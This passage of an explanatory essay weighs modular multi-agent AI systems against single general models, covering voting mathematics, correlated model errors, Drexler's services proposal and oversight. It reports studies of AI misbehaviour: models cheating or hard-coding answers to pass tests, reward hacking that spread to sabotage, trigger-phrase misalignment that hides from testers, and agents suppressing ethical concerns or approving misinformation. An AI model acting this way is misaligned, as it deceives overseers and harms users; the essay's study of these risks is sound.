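*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests reliability on much easier problems. The researchers, at Google, wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group differ only in details such as names or layout. They put each question to 18 models six times, without letting the models use tools.

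The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%.

If attempts had failed independently, the average would have been about 60%. It was higher because the models repeatedly failed the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% with one try and 97.9% when only one of four tries had to be right, so retrying almost never helped. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time. These repeated failures spoil fewer jobs than the formula predicts, but a second attempt by the same model won't fix them.

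The smallest models were much less consistent. GPT-6 Luna was right on 74.8% of single tries but got all 16 answers right for only 25.6% of groups. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made an error while carrying out a simple procedure on text, and 111 of them involved the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Such errors are a risk for long chains built from small general models. Fine-tuning a model on one such procedure might remove the errors, but the study included no models trained that way.

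More reasoning made models more consistent, though mostly on text. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right for 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and symbols, compared with 55.1% at low effort. On images, this share rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of all wrong answers.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from the first half of 2026 had failed, so these figures are not ordinary error rates. People tried one question from each group and answered 90.8% of these correctly.

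### Checking the work between parts

The argument that separate parts raise reliability has three premises:

- A part with one narrow job receives few kinds of input, so developers can test it on thousands of examples and learn its error rate.
- It passes on its result in a fixed form, which software or another model can check before the next part uses it.
- When a check fails, the system repeats only that step.

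Suppose a part makes a mistake with probability *e*, checks at the boundary catch and repair a share *c* of those mistakes, and the handover causes a new mistake with probability *h*. Dividing the work then lowers the error rate if

*h* < *c* × *e*.

If parts fail 1% of the time and checks catch 80% of those failures, handovers must fail less than 0.8% of the time. A single agent also checks its own work, so *c* should include only the mistakes that the agent would have missed.

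The value of *c* may be low in practice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of how multi-agent systems fail, found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system finished normally and gave a plausible but useless answer. Software that checks only the form of a result would miss most of these failures, so a model has to check the content.

Models often check results badly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compared failed and successful runs of agents that diagnose faults, using three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent approved a bad result in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Of all the kinds of mistake in the study, approving a bad result best separated failed runs from successful ones.

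The whole system also needs testing, even if every part has been tested. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that parts can interact to cause an accident even when each works as its designers intended.

### What a vote can add

A system can reduce errors at a step by attempting it several times and taking the most common answer. Suppose each of three attempts is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.9³ = 72.9%, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If the attempts always fail together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single attempt.

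The difference is much larger over a long chain. The table shows how voting affects a 100-step job when each attempt is right 99% of the time.

| Method | Right at each step | Right at all 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 37% |
| Three attempts that always fail together | 99% | 37% |
| Three attempts that share one outcome at 40% of steps | 99.6% | 66% |
| Three attempts with independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |

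### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using different models makes errors more independent, but less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of results and 42% in another, compared with 33% and about 13% expected by chance. Accurate models shared more errors than weak ones, even when they came from different companies.

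Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel gains from having more members. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. However many models with this correlation join the panel, it can never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

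*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a legal test, where models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the vote and for the best single model in both studies.

| Test | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
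| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

Weaker members also lower a panel's accuracy, but after accounting for each model's accuracy, Kohli still found that the panels scored 8 to 22 points below what independent voters would have achieved. Some of the shared "errors" on sentence pairs may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

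No vote, router or cascade can give a right answer if all its models are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 5.2% of the problems, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would score at most 94.8%. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and a perfect method of choosing among them would have scored 96.7%, but the routers Chen built gained almost none of the difference.

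For a model that checks another's work, accuracy seems to matter more than coming from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, both accept a false claim with probability

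*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If both models accept 10% of false claims, switching to different families lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%, while keeping the same family and halving both error rates lowers it to 2.0%. In the measurements, using different families lowered shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

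Developers may do better to measure which models fail differently than to rely on company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups of models by an estimate of how differently they produce text. On all ten tests, these groups gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups, though the difference was usually less than two per hundred questions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a second checker helped most when one model tended to withhold a verdict and the other tended to give one, whichever families they came from.

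None of these studies tests whether fine-tuned specialists share fewer errors. The closest evidence suggests that specialists made from one base model will share more errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a common base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points. In one extreme case, a Llama model for text and a related one that also reads images gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Fine-tuning could still change the errors on the task it targets. But if a company saves money by running all its specialists as adapters on one set of weights, their errors will probably be less independent.

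Specialised models also don't normally vote on the same step, because each does a different one. In a network like Fin's, one model detects the language and another writes the answer. To compare two outputs for the same step, the developer has to add a second model for that step, and could do so just as easily with copies of a general model.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) made the strongest case for dividing work into very small parts. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

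Their system gives each move to a new agent. The agent sees the strategy for the puzzle, the position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. The system then works as follows:

1. It asks several copies of the same model for the next move.
2. It throws away any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, because these are signs of confused reasoning.
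3. It counts identical answers as votes, and keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.
4. It passes the winning position to the next agent.

With *k* = 3, three matching answers settle a move at once. If the first three votes split two to one, the leading answer needs two more to win by four votes to one. When each vote is right with probability *p* and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

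*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 3, the probability of choosing the correct answer is 99.9%, compared with 97.2% for a simple majority of three. The system needs 3.7 attempts on average, because it takes extra votes only when answers disagree.

If the model errs once in 1,000 moves, roughly the rate the researchers measured for short answers, it has practically no chance of making a million moves correctly without voting. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model that does not reason at length before answering, and the system solved the puzzle without error.

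The vote has to come after each small step. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, two attempts at a single step usually match, but an attempt at 500 steps is completely right only 0.7% of the time. A system that voted on whole solutions would hardly ever find two that agreed.

Errors were close to independent in this task. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. Over the full million moves, however, a few had far higher error rates than the rest for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Throwing out badly formatted answers reduced these repeated errors. On Humanity's First Exam, where models often fail a question every time, the same voting method would produce wrong answers with high confidence.

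The puzzle suits this method for several reasons. The steps are known in advance, and the researchers supplied the strategy. A short description of the disks contains everything the next agent needs. Each move has one right answer, so votes are easy to count, whereas two good replies to a customer rarely have the same wording. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one.

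*LEAD* (2026) uses two puzzles to test a design in which each agent gets only the current state. The paper notes that this stops errors from building up in the context. But an agent without the history cannot look back to find where an earlier step went wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues say the central open question is whether important real jobs can be divided this finely. In early experiments, they had agents divide up the multiplication of large numbers while other agents voted on each proposed division, and they describe the results as promising. Every agent in the million-step run used the same weights, so its result supports dividing work among many contexts but does not directly support using specialised models. The researchers do expect broader systems to need different models for different roles.

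### When handovers cause the errors

Cognition drew almost the opposite conclusion from building its coding agent. Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025) sets out two principles. The first is that agents should share context, including the full record of what each has done, not only messages. The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

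In the example, the task is to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One subagent builds the moving background and another builds the bird. The first misreads its task and makes something that looks like Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves wrongly and doesn't look like part of a game. The last agent has to combine them. Giving both subagents the original request removes some of the misunderstanding, but they may still choose different visual styles, because neither sees the other's choices. The game could then be wrong even though each part passes its own test, with a background that scrolls and a bird that flies.

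Yan also describes a failed attempt to use a small model for a narrow job. In 2024, large models were bad at producing code changes in the required format, so many coding tools had a large model describe the change and a small one rewrite the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions and made the wrong edit. By mid-2025, a single model more often did both steps. Yan therefore recommends a single agent with one continuous history, adding a second model to condense the history for very long jobs. This second model can be a specialist, as Cognition had fine-tuned a small model for the purpose.

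Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for such failures across seven multi-agent systems, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They defined 14 types of failure, then used a language model to label 1,642 records of agents at work. The table gives each type's share of all the failures they found.

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
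| System design (44.2%) | Repeating steps already done | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
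| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

These shares are weaker evidence that handovers cause errors than the study's title suggests. A single agent can also repeat steps, drift from its task or act against its own reasoning. Failures that clearly require several agents, such as withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and stepping out of an assigned role, make up about 4%. Dividing the work probably causes more failures than that, since an agent may repeat a step because it doesn't know another has already done it. Nobody can tell how many more without comparing single agents on the same tasks.

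The models also date from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones are better at following instructions and deciding when to stop. The mix of failures also changes with the design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own context. Those three types make up about a fifth of the failures in the table. But agents that hold private information for different people can fail in new ways.

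Since a large share of the failures involve verification, better checking might reduce them without giving up separate agents. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall goal to ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company, its success rate on programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. In the Google and MIT comparison of team designs, errors also spread less when an orchestrator checked the subagents' work.

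### A reviewer with a fresh context

Cognition's review agent finds two bugs per code change, 58% of them severe. It works best without the context held by Devin, the company's coding agent. This seems to break Cognition's own first principle, that agents should share context.

Yan argues that two agents with the same weights can make different mistakes, because what an agent does depends heavily on its context. A second copy that starts afresh will not help with a picture that the model always misreads. But for errors such as a bug that Devin missed because its context was crowded, a fresh context may provide the independence that developers hope to get from a different model.

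The reviewer's lack of context can also lead it to object to something the user asked for or suggest work outside the task. Devin, which still has the full history, therefore decides which reported bugs to fix. Without this step, the two agents could go back and forth indefinitely or override the user's instructions. Cognition, which sells both agents, gives no figures for missed bugs or false alarms, so the size of the net gain is uncertain.

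This arrangement still follows the second principle, because only Devin changes the code. Yan reports that multi-agent systems work best when one agent writes and the others advise or criticise. Teams of agents that write at the same time have produced impressive demonstrations, such as a web browser and a compiler, but those projects had a simple test of success. In most software, agents must make many choices that no test covers. Cognition also has not yet solved the problem of getting an agent to report a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

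## Whether separate parts are easier to oversee

In 2024, Douglas expected separate agents mainly because he thought people could oversee them more easily. *Modular oversight* means checking, restricting, correcting and replacing the parts of a system separately.

### What people can do with separate parts

Suppose a company uses three agents, called the reader, the checker and the payer, to pay its suppliers. The reader opens incoming documents and fills in a record with the supplier's name, bank account, amount and order number. The checker compares the record with the company's orders and its list of suppliers. The payer sends the money once the checker has approved the record.

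| What people can do | In the invoice system | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read messages between parts | Staff compare the reader's record with the original document | The record omits a note that disputes the amount |
| Limit data and permissions | The reader handles documents from strangers but can't move money; the payer can pay only listed accounts | The payer knows too little to notice a suspicious payment |
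| Test a part alone | Developers run the reader on 5,000 old invoices with known answers | The test has no invoices in a currency that a new supplier uses |
| Replace a part | A better reader takes over, and the other two agents stay the same | The new reader writes dates in a different order, and the checker misreads them |
| Assign blame | Staff find the first record in which the account number is wrong | Every record is correct, but nobody had the job of spotting duplicates |

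Copies of one general model can fill all three roles, because ordinary software decides what each agent sees and which tools it can use. A single agent that does the whole job can also keep a log and have a spending limit. But it would both read strangers' documents and make payments, so an instruction hidden in an invoice would reach an agent able to act on it.

Separate weights add another safeguard. A small model trained only to fill in records may be unable to plan a fraud, even if someone gives it the wrong permissions.

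### Drexler's case for separate services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the fullest case for building advanced AI from parts. Much AI safety research at the time concerned a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that could do any intellectual task, improve itself and pursue long-term goals. Drexler instead proposed *comprehensive AI services*, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together the services can do any task, because they can build new services.

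The argument has six main premises:

- A collection of services can do whatever a general agent could, so people have little practical reason to build the agent.
- Training a part hard for a bounded task narrows its behaviour, because effort spent on anything else is waste. Such parts would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination".
- People can control a system without understanding the inside of each part, by deciding what information it receives, what it keeps and how much computation it gets.
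- Developers can test each part separately. A part that isn't inside an agent with its own goals has less reason to deceive the testers.
- Parts that different teams build independently can review one another's work, offer rival proposals and look for weaknesses.
- A collection of services need not behave like a single agent with a goal of its own.

Drexler was least certain about the last premise. Connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and Drexler called for research on how to avoid this. *Reframing Superintelligence* also warns that services could help people do harm or build the dangerous agents that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

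A service in this sense can use a great deal of knowledge. Drexler's example is translation, which improves with knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, even though the task is only to turn a text from one language into another. The proposal limits each part's task, so the models do not have to be small.

### Objections to the proposal

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, raises the main objection, which is that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the invoice system, a payer that only fills in bank transfers is easy to check. One that negotiates with suppliers and decides which bills to delay is more useful but much harder to check.

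If every part is simple, something else has to make the difficult decisions. Ngo suspected this would be an overseer that assigns work to the other services. To handle new tasks, the overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out and monitor long plans. It would therefore resemble the agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Drexler might reply that the overseer could also consist of bounded services, but in Ngo's view that would leave open whether a divided overseer could compete.

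Ngo also doubted that much complex work divides cleanly into separate tasks. To write a commentary on Drexler's ideas, Ngo needed a general impression of them, and that impression changed during the writing. It was unclear how one service could hold the impression while another wrote the text. Many services would also need the same abilities, so combining them would be more efficient. Once a chief executive could no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company would have little reason to keep the executive. The services might then merge into one system told to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

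These objections mostly concern whether services would remain competitive. Ngo thought superintelligent services, if they existed, would be significantly less likely than a superintelligent unified agent to cause an existential catastrophe.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, raised a similar doubt in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*. Shah expected services to arrive first because they need less computation, but expected a single agent to outperform them at most tasks later. In vision and language, systems trained as a whole had already beaten systems that people assembled from designed parts. Shah also questioned the premise about narrow behaviour, because a model rewarded in training only for a bounded task may still do things its training never covered if it can learn or plan while in use.

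Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs which act for themselves will outcompete tools that only advise people. One reason is speed. If human checks take up a share *s* of the total time, then even making every other step instant speeds up the process by a factor of at most

1 / *s*.

If checks take half of the total time, making the agents faster can at most double the speed of the whole system. If staff approve every record in the invoice system, speeding up the agents soon makes little difference, and the company has more and more reason to drop the approvals.

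Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. It can also decide not to act when acting doesn't help, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool. This is a strong argument against a system in which people approve everything, but a weaker one against Drexler's proposal as a whole, because services can be agents as long as their tasks are bounded.

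### Which predictions have held

Drexler was largely right about how people would use AI. Most of it reaches them as products for particular jobs, such as coding or customer service. Companies generally improve models in a separate development process, and a model's weights stay fixed while customers use it. Large agent systems divide work among many subagents, as Drexler's picture of coordinated services suggests.

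The models behind these products look less like Drexler's picture. OpenAI released GPT-2 a month after *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared, and developers have since built most services on a small number of general models. Ngo's expectation that reusing the same abilities would be efficient has therefore held up well. Shah's expectation about performance has also held up in several fields, including the mathematics and programming contests where general models overtook specialised systems.

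Branwen was right that customers would want AI that acts. Agents also work for longer than they used to. A software task that would take a person a week still has an end, but it leaves much more room for planning than translating a sentence.

In many systems, a strong general model now acts as the overseer that Ngo described, although usually for one job at a time. This doesn't show that such overseers are dangerous, and no one has shown whether a unified agent with long-term goals would be safe. The evidence so far supports dividing work into roles more than building a different model for each role.

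### Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. They warn that developers may be unable to predict a group's harmful behaviour from what they know about its members. For example, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high by watching the market, without communicating. When many agents contribute to a harmful result, it is also hard to decide who is responsible, which the researchers call a "problem of many hands".

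Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, nevertheless think that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI. People could regulate the visible dealings between agents instead of having to align one opaque process of thought. But this would take a lot of machinery, including:

- a permanent identity for each agent, tied to a legal owner
- records that nobody can alter
- barriers between groups of agents, such as those that run code and those that can read sensitive data
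- automatic halts when activity becomes abnormal

Each agent would also have to be safe by itself. Tomašev and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Their main concern is a network that forms among many owners without anyone designing it. A company that builds its own network can include such safeguards from the start.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether good conduct carries over from one agent to a group. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. In ten, the AI wrote a consultant's proposal, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. These tasks were based on actions US federal agencies had taken against companies. In the other two, the AI wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles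 attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Every agent in a group ran the same model as the single agent. With Claude Opus 4.1, groups did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. A language model graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using principles adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned full marks. Excluding refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system wrote them also scored the single agents' conduct higher, averaging 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for groups.

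The agents' records suggest two causes. First, managers divided each job into narrow pieces and often left out ethical limits they had not been told to pass on. An agent preparing financial projections did not consider who might be harmed, whereas a single agent could see the whole problem. Second, in the news task, 30 of 50 single-agent runs combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while in 37 of 50 group runs the program relied on a language model alone.

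Second, agents that noticed a problem often failed to stop it. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them and then removed them from later emails. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced program itself but approved the strategy without objecting. Simple forms of review did not solve the problem.

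Limiting the information a part receives makes modular oversight harder, because it also limits the harm that part can detect. If the part that makes payments receives only an account number and an amount, it can't detect that the invoice describes a bribe. Someone has to give the relevant rule to a part that also has the information to apply it.

A newer model reduced the problem in most settings. The table shows how much the ethics score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed when a group replaced a single agent.

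| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between working alone and working in groups nearly disappeared in two settings. In the third, the model behaved better both alone and in groups, but the gap was as large as before. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap, like Opus 4.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini did not show the same pattern, although GPT-4.1's ethics scores were already low when it worked alone.

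*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that studies of this kind don't establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Some of the groups' bad conduct may have come from faults in Opus 4.1 that appeared only when agents had narrow roles, and the improvement with Opus 4.5 fits this explanation. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which better business results tend to require worse conduct, so a group that searches more widely for a profitable answer tends to score lower on ethics. The experiment is good evidence that developers must test the group as well as its members, but it isn't good evidence that groups behave worse in ordinary work.

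All the agents in a group shared one set of weights, so the experiment tested only the effect of separate contexts and roles. Specialised weights could make the problem worse if narrow training left an agent less able to recognise concerns outside its job, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether narrow training gives narrow behaviour

Unexpected evidence since 2025 challenges Drexler's second premise, that training for one task narrows behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

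The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. When users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer-security class, the fine-tuned model did not start giving hostile answers. In another version, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a certain phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers mostly when the phrase was present, so someone who tested it without the phrase could have judged it safe.

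In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model and found a pattern of internal activity associated with morally bad characters in its training text. Fine-tuning on bad examples strengthened this pattern, and the researchers could increase or reduce the hostile behaviour by changing the pattern directly. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned to act like the kind of character who would write such answers. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

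Using a small model or little training compute does not prevent emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a single rank-1 LoRA adapter was enough to cause it in a larger one.

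The researchers in these experiments deliberately chose harmful examples. Anthropic reported a case closer to ordinary development in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training. The model learned to cheat, and in other situations it also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users.

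Any of three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With the third, the model still learned to cheat but did not become worse in other ways, probably because cheating no longer implied a bad character. After safety training that used only ordinary conversations, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

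These results weaken Drexler's premise as it applies to specialists made by fine-tuning a general model. Fine-tuning leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, including what it has learned about how bad characters behave. A small model trained from scratch on one task would fit the premise better. What a part can do also matters. An invoice reader that can only fill in four fields cannot give hostile advice, although it could still enter a false account number.

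Fine-tuning on good examples usually doesn't cause this problem. But an agent's logs may contain shortcuts that happened to pass a test, and a company that trains specialists on those logs could teach them more than it intended. This is another reason to test each specialist on matters outside its job.

### Whether cheap parts behave as well as the best model

A network's cheaper parts may also be less honest than the best general model. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

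| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Suppose three agents work on a job, each has one opportunity to cheat, and they decide independently. If two of them run on Astra and one on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chance that at least one cheats is

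1 − 0.992² × 0.372 = 63%.

If all three run on Astra, the figure is 2.4%. The least honest part almost entirely determines the result, so using a cheaper model for one part can undo the benefit of using a well-behaved model for the others.

The figures show that a company can't assume a cheap model behaves like an expensive one, even if it gets the same score on the task. This isn't evidence that small models cheat because they are small, since the models compared come from different companies and generations, and their developers trained them differently. Google's Flash models are its cheaper line, for example, but Gemini 3.8 Flash is also from an earlier generation than Gemini 4 Neon. None of the five is a small model fine-tuned for one narrow job.

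How much a part can cheat also depends on its job. The invoice reader has few ways to appear successful without reading the document, and staff can compare its record with the original. A coding agent that can edit its own tests has many more ways to fake success. Mane, for example, found that a cheap model had hard-coded the expected answer. Cheap models are therefore less risky in jobs where someone else has the correct answer, which are mostly the simple, repeated jobs people already recommend them for.

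### What messages in plain text reveal

When agents communicate in ordinary language, people can read what they told one another. Shen and colleagues could see from the emails that some agents had raised concerns and that others had cut them off. If a single agent had weighed the same concerns without writing them down, the researchers might have known only that the final proposal was bad.

The messages made the failure easier to explain but did not prevent it, because nobody was reading them while the agents worked. A company that relies on messages needs someone to read them in time, and the number of possible conversations grows quickly. If any of *n* agents can write to any other, there are

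*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs to watch. That is 3 pairs for three agents, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. If every message has to go through an orchestrator, a hundred subagents have only a hundred channels, but the orchestrator then needs especially careful oversight. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a large enough volume of decisions could make human checking infeasible.

An arrangement that is easier to oversee does not necessarily behave better. Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancies that differed in size, roles and communication patterns. Those with a hierarchy or a central hub scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, and the overall gap between groups and single agents did not depend much on structure.

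A message also shows only what one agent passed to another, and an approval shows even less. In Shen and colleagues' software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own work, so the log of approvals made the work look more carefully reviewed than it was.

A single general model can also write its reasoning in plain text, but it may use information from its context that the text never mentions. In a network, people can check what information one agent passes to another. If the checker receives only the reader's record, all its information about the invoice comes through that record, regardless of what either model computes internally. This advantage disappears if the agents have other ways to share information, such as a common folder or messages made of internal numbers.

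### One model to align, audit and monitor

The best safety argument for one general model is that people can concentrate their effort on it. Tomašev and colleagues describe how the developer of a single system can measure its abilities, examine its alignment and add safeguards before releasing it. A large developer can also spend far more on this work than a company that fine-tunes a model to process its own invoices.

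A network needs more tests than a single general model. If a company has nine specialised models and updates each twice a year, it releases 18 new versions a year. Each version needs its own safety test, and the company also has to test the new combination of models. With one general model updated twice a year, it would release only two new versions, although it would have to test each on all nine jobs.

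The disadvantage is that a flaw in the one model is present in every job. Suppose that any model has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that testers miss. If all nine jobs use one model, there is a 10% chance that all nine are affected and a 90% chance that none is. If they use nine models with independent flaws, the chance that at least one job is affected rises to

1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%,

but the chance that all nine are affected is one in a billion. The expected number of affected jobs is 0.9 in both cases.

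Whether a single model or a set of specialists is safer depends on how the jobs are connected. The single model is safer if a flaw in any one job could cause a disaster. If the checker has to catch the reader's mistakes, it helps for their flaws to be independent. But specialists made from the same base model will probably share many flaws, so a company that uses them may have nine versions to test without gaining much independence.

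The argument for a single audit also assumes that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well in all its jobs. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, cast doubt on this in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Alignment training "often generalizes poorly", Lindsey wrote, and attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One example is the experiment in which safety training worked in conversation but not in all agentic tasks. The consultancy experiment also gives reason for doubt, because Opus 4.1 behaved differently when it had a narrow role in a group.

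Both designs therefore depend on how training generalises. Specialised models are safe only if narrow training has narrow effects. For a general model, a single audit is enough only if alignment training improves its behaviour across many tasks. There is evidence against both assumptions, since bad habits learned on a narrow task have sometimes spread to many others, and good conduct has often failed to spread. Developers can correct a general model once and use the corrected version everywhere, but they still have to check that the correction works in each job.

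A company can keep most of the benefits of separate parts, and have only one model to audit, by using copies of one well-tested model. The reader, checker and payer would have the same weights but different instructions, data and permissions. Staff could still read the records, test each role and trace a wrong payment to its source. However, the company would lose the protection of a reader that is too limited to do much harm, and the checker would be less independent than one built on a different model. Using a different model for the checker alone could restore some of that independence.

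## Whether an AI firm can be trained as one system

In the invoice example, three copies of one model do the work of a small accounts office. In a January 2025 essay, *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagined a whole company of this kind. Copies of a few very capable AIs replace Google's engineers and its 30,000 middle managers. A central model, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar" after the chief executive Sundar Pichai, directs the copies and learns from everything they see. Patel was only "25% sure" that firms of human-level AIs would work roughly like this. If they did, developers might also train the whole firm as one system, on a single signal such as profit.

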